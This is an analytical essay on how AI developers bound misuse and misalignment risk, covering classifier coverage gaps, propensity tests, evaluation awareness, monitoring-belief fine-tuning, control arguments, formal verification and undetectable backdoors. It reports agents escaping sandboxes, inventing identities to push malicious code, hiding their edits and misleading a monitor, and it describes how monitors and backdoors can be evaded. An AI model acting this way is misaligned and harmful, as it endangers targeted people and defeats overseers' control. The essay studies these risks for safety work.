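Even a perfect classifier protects only the traffic it checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Red-teamers' hours of work on the classifiers provided no evidence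 about this route to the model during those months.

The effort needed to misuse a system depends on the easiest route, as well as on the attacker who needs the least effort. In this case, one route was to get a job with a contractor. Anthropic acknowledges that a malicious person could probably have done so before April 2026, and that many of the vendors' checks would not have stopped them. Averaging over the gap in classifier coverage would also be wrong. If classifiers cover 99% of traffic and stop 95% of the harmful requests in it, they stop about 94% of harmful requests overall, but only if attackers use the same routes as everyone else. Attackers who know about the gap will use it, and the classifiers will stop none of the requests they send that way.

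Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 review every message people sent through the platforms in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but nearly all came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar problems exist. The setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging, so Anthropic could not have found the gap from the classifiers' own records.

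Other gaps are smaller or intentional. During the first trial of the classifiers, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced the result to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after a classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic planned from the start to give some users access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict. For those users, the safety case depends on how well the company vets them. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) accordingly lists access control as a safeguard separate from monitoring.

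Coverage is easier to test than resistance to attack. A developer can take a request that the classifiers should block, send it through every route to the model, and check whether they block it. But this tests only the routes that someone has thought to list, and Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted the contractor platforms.

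## Can good behaviour in tests bound what a model does elsewhere?

Red-teamers study how people could make a model do harm, but a model that works as an agent may also do harm that nobody asked for. If the model is too capable for an inability argument, its developer has to show that it almost never tries to do such harm, which requires an upper bound on its propensity. The rule of three would give such a bound from a random sample of real situations, but developers usually want the bound before release, when they have no real situations to sample. Instead, they invent test situations and assume that the model behaves the same way elsewhere.

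When testers measure a model's capabilities, they can make up for some of what they don't know by working harder than attackers will, for example by fine-tuning the model. This doesn't work for measuring propensity, or what the model tends to do, because the training may change the tendency. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case running more of the same tests won't help.

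### The same models in three scenarios

Anthropic built three simulated scenarios after its models had attacked real systems. The first recreates a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, where severe harm includes faking an identity or planting malicious code. In the second, the model can't finish a coding task without trying to cross the boundary of its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in). The third imitates parts of an attack that OpenAI agents carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

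| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Attacks on the simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The ranking of the models changes with the scenario. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than any other model, but did less harm than most of them in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave, yet did severe harm in a third of the hacking runs. Testers who had run only the third scenario would have found no misbehaviour by Mythos 5. That scenario can reveal misbehaviour, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The zeros are therefore some evidence of how the other models behave in that scenario,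 but they put no limit on what the same models do in the other two.

These figures come from scenarios in which an automated auditor actively tried to provoke misbehaviour, so they aren't rates for real use. Anthropic doesn't know how often customers give a model an impossible task with unclear limits. If one real task in 10,000 were like the hacking exercise, Mythos 5.1's 33% would add about 0.003 percentage points to its overall rate of severe harm, compared with 0.33 points if one in 100 were.

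### What nine bad runs out of 43 can bound

Misbehaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence later results. Each case proves that a model will misbehave in that way in at least one situation. If testers also count how often the misbehaviour occurs, they get a lower bound on its rate in that setting.

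The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) obtained such a count by accident while testing models on simulated networks in July 2026, with internet access deliberately left open and the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of 122 runs across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several identities to press the maintainers into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainers refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

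Mythos 5 had nine bad runs in 43, or 21%. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson method, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, gives a 95% interval from 10% to 36%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one bad run in 35, the interval is 0.07% to 15%. The intervals overlap only slightly, so Mythos 5 probably behaved worse in this setting.

The population behind the 10% and the 36% is further runs of Mythos 5 on the same two simulated networks, with the internet open, the classifiers off and the same share of faulty instructions. That last condition matters a lot. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some prompts wrongly put the network needed for the solution off limits, and that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with such prompts. An institute that fixed its prompts would be sampling from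 a different population. (Faulty prompts don't explain everything, since AISI found that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.)

The interval is also too narrow because it treats the runs as independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The result clearly rules out any claim that Mythos 5 almost never exceeds its instructions in hacking exercises of this kind. It is very weak evidence of how the model behaves when a customer asks it to tidy a spreadsheet. So AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the model is to exceed its instructions in other contexts or outside testing.

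### What earlier assessments had claimed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

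A few months earlier, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR, an outside assessor, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's core finding, according to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments, in which agents run without their company's permission. METR was warning that it couldn't rule out such deployments, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't contradict its finding.

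Anthropic's earlier claims were mostly comparisons. In April 2026 it wrote that Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but noted that the model sometimes took concerning actions to get around obstacles. The system card for Mythos 5 then described the new model's behaviour in tests as "roughly comparable" to that of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous release. In the later hacking scenario, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The system card may have been right about the situations it covered, but they didn't include a scenario like this one, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

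The audit also missed the significance of a training choice. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour. A test suite that shows so little difference between two such versions can't support a tight bound on how much worse one model is than another.

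### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A simple calculation shows how it weakens a clean run. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests, and misbehaves at a rate u in situations it takes to be real. Even if it never misbehaves in a test it recognises, the rate q that testers see is at least (1 − a) × u. The rate in situations that the model takes to be real is therefore at most

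u ≤ q/(1 − a).

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound on q is 0.1%. If the model recognised 29% of the tests, the bound on u is only slightly higher, at 0.14%. If it recognised 99% of them, the bound is 10%, and if it recognised them all, there is no bound. The formula also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use, but the tests that are easiest to disguise may not.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The formula needs an upper bound on *a*, but counting the transcripts in which a model raises this possibility gives only a lower bound, because models don't put everything they process into words.

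*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a search for sabotage of safety research by four leading models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It found no confirmed cases. Nexairi Mentis reports that one of the models, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, brought up testing unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did. When the researchers asked directly, both could distinguish the tests from real deployment. Making tests more realistic may therefore reduce how often a model mentions them without removing its ability to recognise them. The same two models often refused to take part in safety-relevant tasks, so the absence of confirmed sabotage also rests on fewer completed tasks than the number of trials suggests.

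Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, every harmful run included reasoning that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but described the people as bots or actors. If a model does more harm because it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the test overstates how often it would do harm in real situations.

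A developer can't dismiss misbehaviour in a test just because the model said it was a test, since models are not good at telling tests from real use. During one real incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the open internet as a simulation, and Anthropic at first took this as an honest mistake. When its researchers reran the model from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

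Because either effect is possible, improvements are hard to interpret. Both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models misbehaved far less than Mythos 5 in recreations of the incident. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may be part of the reason, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Anthropic has some controlled evidence for its view. It took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and continued the training with a wider range of alignment tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. The training probably had a real effect, but these scores also came from simulated scenarios, so they can't show how much of the improvement would persist outside them.

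### Teaching a model that nobody is watching

A tester can tell a model that monitoring is off, but a model that hides its goals from its developers may suspect a trap. In *Propensities Please*, Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026) try to make the claim believable by fine-tuning the model on invented documents that treat it as fact. The documents might, for instance, describe a technical fault that disables the monitor. They are meant to change what the model believes about oversight without changing its goals. The researchers then compare how often the model misbehaves when the prompt describes working monitoring with how often it does so when the prompt contains a cue that monitoring is off.

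| Test | Monitoring off, before fine-tuning | Monitoring off, after | Monitoring on, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding bad news from a customer | 11% | 90% | little change |
| Cheating on five coding tasks with a faulty test | 16% | 58% | 0% and 0% |
| Cheating on two further coding tasks | 39% | 100% | 3% and 32% |

The second row shows how far a clean run can mislead. The model did not cheat in any of its 100 monitored attempts. Treated as one sample, those attempts give an upper bound of about 3% on the cheating rate, and the bound is sound for monitored attempts. But the fine-tuned model cheated in more than half of the attempts in which the prompt said that the monitor was down.

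In that experiment, the share of responses that accepted the cue rose from 48% to 84%. Among those responses, the share that cheated rose from 33% to 67%. Responses that doubted the cue never cheated, before or after training. The method is supposed to increase acceptance, but the rise in cheating among responses that accepted the cue is harder to interpret. The model may have believed the cue more firmly, or the training may have made it more willing to cheat.

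To allow for such side effects, Haroen and colleagues measure the gap between the two conditions. Training that made a model worse in general would raise both rates, as it seems to have done in the last row, where cheating under active monitoring rose from 3% to 32%. Even there, the gap widened from 36 to 68 percentage points. In another set of tests, on falsifying data, misbehaviour rose by up to 45 points with the cue that the documents supported but hardly at all with other cues. These results are fairly good evidence that the documents changed a specific belief. However, the fine-tuning often damaged the models' reasoning. A damaged model is a poor guide to the original, so the researchers had to add a training step to limit the damage.

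The method has not yet caught a model that conceals its goals naturally. The researchers looked for one among 13 open-weight models and found none that did so reliably, so they tested the method on three artificial examples. They prompted two models to pursue a hidden goal only when confident that nobody was watching. The third was a model that Redwood Research, a non-profit, had trained to seek reward. The experiments therefore show that the method can bring out a propensity that people have instilled through prompting or training.

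Haroen and colleagues treat the gaps as lower bounds because the invented documents may not fully convince a model. They also say that a null result doesn't show that a model has nothing to hide. Their method plays roughly the same role for propensity as fine-tuning does for capability, since it is a stronger search that can raise a low estimate. Fine-tuning also helps to set upper bounds, but their method can't yet do so because nobody knows how suspicious a real schemer would remain under it.

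### Assuming that the model would if it could

A developer can avoid the problem by not relying on the model's good intentions. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposes three arguments of this kind. The developer can show that the model is unable to scheme, that it is unable to cause the harm even by scheming, or that control measures would prevent the harm even if the model tried to get around them. Evidence that the model is aligned can support the case, but the three arguments don't depend on it.

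The bound works as follows. If p is the share of opportunities in which the model attempts the harm and h is the chance that an attempt succeeds, harm occurs in a share p × h of opportunities. Since p can't exceed 1,

p × h ≤ h.

If h, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is at most 0.1%, a deployment with 10,000 opportunities will produce at most 10 successes on average, even if the model tries every time. Calculating this limit doesn't require knowing the model's goals or whether it recognised a test.

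The drawback is that h must be low even when the model performs as well as it can. This is a claim about capability, and a scheming model would have a reason to do badly on tests of its ability to scheme. The developer therefore has to do all the elicitation work that other inability arguments require.

Balesni and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many of the assumptions these arguments require had not been confidently satisfied. Since then, growing capabilities have made the inability versions harder to defend. In its 2025 case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind could still cite low scores for stealth. By July 2026 Mythos 5 was sustaining a campaign of deception against real people over many steps, and AISI said that human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier, kept some of its attempts from succeeding. For models like this, the developer mostly has to rely on the argument from control.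 The assumption that p equals 1 also makes the bound very loose for a model that in fact behaves well.

### Arguing that a misaligned model would have shown it

Anthropic takes another route in its August 2026 risk report, which covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model as of 15 July. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that the company uses to evaluate and restrain them. If that is right, a severely misaligned model would probably have left signs of its misalignment. Anthropic has seen misbehaviour, but no sign of severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, and concludes that such misalignment is very unlikely. (The full argument about risk has several more parts.)

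Bayes' rule shows how much the absence of signs is worth. Let m be the probability of severe misalignment before anyone looks, and d the chance that a misaligned model would have revealed itself by now. If nobody has seen any signs, the probability falls to

m(1 − d) / (m(1 − d) + 1 − m).

Suppose m is 10%. If d is 95%, the probability falls to about 0.6%. If d is 50%, it falls only to 5.3%, and if d is zero it stays at 10%, however many clean transcripts the company collects. So clean transcripts lower the probability only to the extent that d is high, and how high d is depends on the bound on covert capabilities.

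Any doubt about that bound limits the conclusion. If there is a 10% chance that the model can hide anything, d can't exceed 90%, and the probability of misalignment in the example can't fall below 1.1%, even if monitoring is perfect for models that can't hide. This assumes that misalignment and skill at hiding are independent. If misaligned models tend to be better at hiding, the minimum is higher.

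The argument is also stronger for frequent misbehaviour than for rare. Suppose oversight has a 95% chance of catching each covert act, independently of the others. A model that has misbehaved once has a 1 in 20 chance of having escaped notice, but for one that has misbehaved three times, the chance of escaping notice every time is only 1 in 8,000. If a model misbehaves only in situations that have not yet come up, oversight has had nothing to catch. Anthropic recognises this difference. It calls unknown misalignment "very unlikely" only if pervasive, and for misalignment that depends on context it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low.

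Tests offer some direct evidence for the bound on covert capabilities. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task while avoiding detection by a monitor. According to *Covert Capabilities*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4–5% of the time under realistic settings, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. These scores are low, but the monitor didn't necessarily catch the model in every failed attempt, because an attempt also fails if the model can't do the side task. The scores are also only lower bounds on what the model can do. A model could fail the test on purpose, and this is a bigger problem here than in other capability tests because a model with strong covert capabilities could be better able to hide it.

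Behaviour outside the tests fits the claim better. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026), written for METR, judges that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, since the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning, logs and other records. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though people only discover incidents that leave evidence. Rein also warns that such records help only while the agent can't tamper with them, and recommends treating the software that records and displays an agent's work as critical to security.

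Anthropic has other evidence. The same oversight found no severe pervasive misalignment in Anthropic's earlier, weaker models, which the company had trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the misalignment was fairly easy to see. The company also examined how it had trained the two models and ran an alignment assessment that it considers robust to evaluation awareness. The comparison with earlier models may be the most useful evidence, because weaker models are less able to hide misalignment. But it helps only if capabilities grow gradually enough for oversight to catch misalignment in an intermediate model before a more capable one can hide it.

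Anthropic's report lists limitations that bear on the same points. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, in which case evidence from earlier models would no longer apply. Evaluation awareness might be more common than it seems, and some context-dependent forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Stronger covert capabilities would weaken nearly all the other evidence, because most of it is that nobody saw bad behaviour.

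A further weakness is that d can be low even for a model with negligible covert capabilities, as the summer's incidents indicate. A low covert capability guarantees at most that misbehaviour leaves traces, which somebody still has to find and understand. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts missed one incident. The monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled is part of the monitoring described in the risk report. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models in these incidents had tried to conceal what they were doing.

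In October, METR reviewed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Reviewers who work from the report alone can check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence it presents, but not whether the monitoring would have caught what it was supposed to catch. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that METR also questioned the risk report's methodology. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the report moderately reassuring, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

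METR's separate investigation of the Claude incidents could test d more directly. Anthropic has agreed to give it at least eight weeks of wide access, including to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. If METR finds serious misbehaviour that Anthropic's own searches missed, d is lower than the company assumed. If it finds none, that will support a higher value of d, but only for misbehaviour that METR's investigators would recognise in a transcript.

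## Can proof or inspection of a model's internals give an upper bound?

Tests, red-teaming and transcript searches all leave some cases out, but a mathematical proof can cover every case. In the notation used for capability, a proof can bound the maximum over the whole set E, including methods nobody has tried, so the bound doesn't depend on the testers' skill.

However, a proof bounds only the property and the system specified in the theorem. Suppose someone proves that a program's output never exceeds 10 for any input between 0 and a million. The theorem would still be true if the program returned 5,000 for an input of −1, or erased the disk before answering.

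### Proving something about a neural network

A neural network verification tool tries to determine whether a network has some property for every input in a stated set. For example, the set might contain a photograph of a cat and every version of it that differs only slightly in each pixel, and the property might be that the network classifies the image as a cat. Researchers compare these tools in a yearly contest, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent report on it.

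The tools can't run the network on every altered photograph, so many of them calculate the range in which each of the network's values must lie. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example. Two inputs each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates their sum and their difference, so each result lies between −2 and 2. The next layer adds the two results. A tool that uses only these ranges calculates that the total lies between −4 and 4. But the second input cancels out, leaving twice the first input, so the total actually lies between −2 and 2.

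The bound of 4 is correct but loose. If the property required a total below 3, the tool would return "unknown", even though the property holds. This looseness can grow quickly as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used the crude calculation for part of their work, their bounds moved by about 4 to 6 units on a four-layer network and by more than 700 on a six-layer one.

A tool can get tighter bounds by splitting the inputs into smaller regions and checking each one, but the number of regions can grow very quickly. For networks built from the common ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin nevertheless obtained a complete proof for a large image classifier with 100 categories, though proofs of this kind usually cover only inputs close to one picture.

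Language models are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier with access only to a model's answers needs, in the worst case, about as many queries as there are possible inputs, which is far too many even for short prompts. The verifier therefore has to use the model's internals or cover only a set of inputs with convenient structure.

### Shorter proofs from knowing the mechanism

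In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the internals of models to construct proofs about their performance. They trained 151 tiny transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer and about 8,300 parameters. The password-locked models described earlier had more than 800,000 times as many parameters.

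There are only 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so the researchers could run each model on all of them, which counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy. They then tried to avoid most of this work by understanding how the models compute the answer. The models attend far more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. A model that is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, must therefore also be right on the sequences that mix them, so a proof has to check only the simple ones. Shorter proofs replace parts of the model with approximations and assume the worst about whatever the approximations leave out.

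| Proof | Arithmetic steps | Accuracy is at least | Error rate is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% |
| Check only the simple sequences | about 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Assume the worst about more parts | about 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% |
| The same, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| A crude approximation of one component | about 2 million | 0.0003% | nearly 100% |

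A safety case would use the last column, since a lower bound on accuracy gives an upper bound on error. The second proof takes about four million times less calculation than the first, but its bound on error is nearly 60 times the true error rate.

The refinement in the third row addresses a problem that the cat-photograph tools also have. When two parts of a calculation depend on the same number, a crude proof uses the worst value for each part separately, even though the number can't be 5 in one part and 60 in the other. Separating out most of what the two parts share doubles the accuracy that the proof can guarantee.

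All these theorems bound an average over equally likely inputs. An attacker could choose inputs from the 4.7% that the second proof doesn't cover, so a safety case about misuse would need a theorem about every input. It would also need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has a formula for "helps someone make a pathogen" as they do for the largest of four numbers.

Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle to proving bounds for larger models was the part of the network they couldn't explain. This part looks like noise, and the errors from ignoring it may largely cancel in practice, but a proof can't assume that they do. When the researchers approximated three of the model's matrices separately, the proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the bound was worthless.

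That obstacle remains. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate the method, using a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. A crosscoder is a second network that redescribes the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of simpler features. If the description is off by at most ε at one layer, and the next layer can magnify a difference by at most K, the error at the next layer is at most

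K × ε + δ,

where δ is the new error added there. Suppose K is 2, δ is 0.01 and the first layer starts with no error. After 12 layers the proven limit is about 41, even if the real error never exceeds 0.01. The researchers got meaningful bounds for single layers but none for the whole model, and they don't consider the procedure practical for large models yet.

Other researchers have asked narrower questions about larger models. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines classifiers that detect harmful prompts, including one built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1-8B. Its method draws boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts and checks whether the classifier flags every point inside, so it doesn't require a definition of harm. The GPT-2 and Llama classifiers failed this check with one box and with several, though a missed point may not correspond to any prompt a person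 could write.

A weaker, probabilistic version gave better results. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to the harmful prompts and proved that the classifier would catch 90% of it for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a more cautious threshold, though that presumably blocks more harmless prompts too. The proofs apply to the fitted distribution, and attackers don't draw their prompts from it.

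Some proofs about language models also give only a lower bound on risk, which can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, gives a rigorous lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

A developer could instead build models that are easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes this approach with small circuits. A solver either confirms that a circuit matches a simple reference program on every input in a declared set or returns a counterexample. The paper doesn't attempt to verify arbitrary language models.

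### Proving something about the software around the model

Proof has advanced much further for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the start-up Theorem. The libraries are covered by OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source code. A fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are about 10^24 inputs of just ten bytes.

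EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic restated what existing fuzz tests check as a property of the compiled program, namely that it exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed check. Claude then wrote a proof, and the proof checker Rocq verified each step, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning. The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library.

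Claude wrote about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. This is good evidence that the theorems were substantive, though a proof about a patched library doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

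The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. It doesn't cover faulty hardware, programs with several threads, or libraries linked while a program runs. It also doesn't cover entry points that the tests never used, or bugs that produce a wrong answer without a crash. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 123 libraries are the successes and don't show what share of all software Claude could verify.

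In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) accepts that proofs can support claims about all inputs, while tests only show that some input produces a given behavior. He still trusts a bug report more readily than an announcement of "formally verified software", because a person can check the bug. A proof depends on definitions and models that people have to get right, and some famous verified systems turned out to have bugs. He wants developers to state which properties they proved and what they assumed without proof.

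*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof about security properties of the messaging app Signal's code. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of definitions and processor description whose accuracy the proof checker does not test. People can review these lines but may miss mistakes. If careful review leaves an average of one mistake serious enough to undermine the theorem per 100,000 lines, the chance of at least one such mistake in the 26,000 lines is about 23%.

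The most useful proof for AI safety would be about the sandbox or permission system around an agent. Whatever the agent writes is an input to that software, so a theorem about every input covers every action the agent could attempt through it. The developer would then have an upper bound on h, the chance that an attempt succeeds, without eliciting the model's best performance. In the 2026 incidents, people had assumed the isolation would hold without verifying it.

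The proofs about the 123 libraries would not supply this bound, because a program that never crashes may still pass on a forbidden request. The theorem would have to be about isolation and include the settings in use, since a perfect sandbox gives no protection if someone leaves the internet connection open by mistake. Even then, an agent could bypass the software by persuading an employee to run its code.

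### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of the harms in a safety case happen in the physical or social world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending proof to such harms. They argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to show that a system is safe, to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Their approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, given the world model.

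The world model is unavoidable because the same output can be harmless or deadly. Whether an instruction to open a valve is dangerous depends on what is in the pipe and who is standing nearby. The proof has to take those facts as premises, and if one of them is false, the conclusion may be false too. In numbers,

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the world model is right) + P(the world model is wrong).

Suppose the proof limits the first term to one in a million, and engineers are 99% confident in the world model. The total is then about 1%, nearly all of it from the chance that the world model is wrong. To bring the total close to one in a million, they would need to show that this chance is also close to one in a million. Evidence for the world model has to come from experiments and observation, which have the same limits as any other test.

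This is the main objection to the proposal, and it is stronger when the AI is capable. A system that searches for the plan with the best predicted result will tend to find the places where the world model is too optimistic, so errors that rarely matter in ordinary use could matter often. The specification is also hard to write. Keles, discussing ordinary software, argues that engineers can define what a correct database does but have no formula for a good user interface. A requirement like "no serious harm to society" is much more like the user interface.

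Supporters of the approach reasonably answer that the world model doesn't have to be exact. It can allow for every speed at which a valve might close, and a proof that covers all of them holds whatever the actual speed is. This should work for a chemical plant, where engineers know the physical limits. It is much less promising for a system that designs drugs or talks to millions of people, because a model broad enough to include every possible reaction would probably rule out nearly every useful action. Dalrymple and colleagues think that guaranteed systems could plausibly stay competitive with others, which is easier to believe of narrow control systems than of general assistants.

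### Looking inside without a proof

Most interpretability research, which studies how networks produce their outputs, doesn't aim at proof. If researchers find a mechanism that recognises a trigger phrase and switches on harmful behaviour, and the behaviour stops when they disable it, they have shown that the mechanism is present. If they find no such mechanism, the model may not have one, or their tools may have missed it. A capability test that finds nothing has the same weakness.

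Current tools miss much of what a model computes. *Interactions between crosscoder features* reports how much of a layer's contribution to performance survived when the crosscoder's description replaced the layer's real activity. More than 90% survived in the first layer, but only 13% in the last. A harmful mechanism could easily be in the missing 87%. A proof would have to assume the worst about that part, while an ordinary interpretability study leaves it unexplained.

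Researchers also usually trace a mechanism on one input at a time, with no guarantee that it works the same way on similar inputs, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their method certifies some statements about a model's attention for a whole neighbourhood of inputs, and they tried it on models up to the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters). *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, because a more faithful account of the mechanism supports a tighter bound.

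Interpretability without proof can still strengthen a safety case. It provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written output, so it may catch a misaligned model whose transcripts show no sign of misalignment. In the earlier calculation, that would raise d, the chance that such a model would have revealed itself. Developers could estimate the improvement by planting mechanisms in models and looking for them. If they find all 20 planted mechanisms, they can be 95% confident that the method catches at least 86% of mechanisms like those. Mechanisms that arise naturally may be different. In the auditing game described earlier, a team that examined internal activity also still suspected all three harmless models.

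### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Better tools would not always solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets anyone with the key get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits.

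Their first construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier checks for a valid signature hidden in the input's fine details and changes its output if it finds one. Without the key, finding even one input on which the original and altered classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature. This makes it impractical to detect the change by testing, though someone who can read the classifier's code might notice the signature check.

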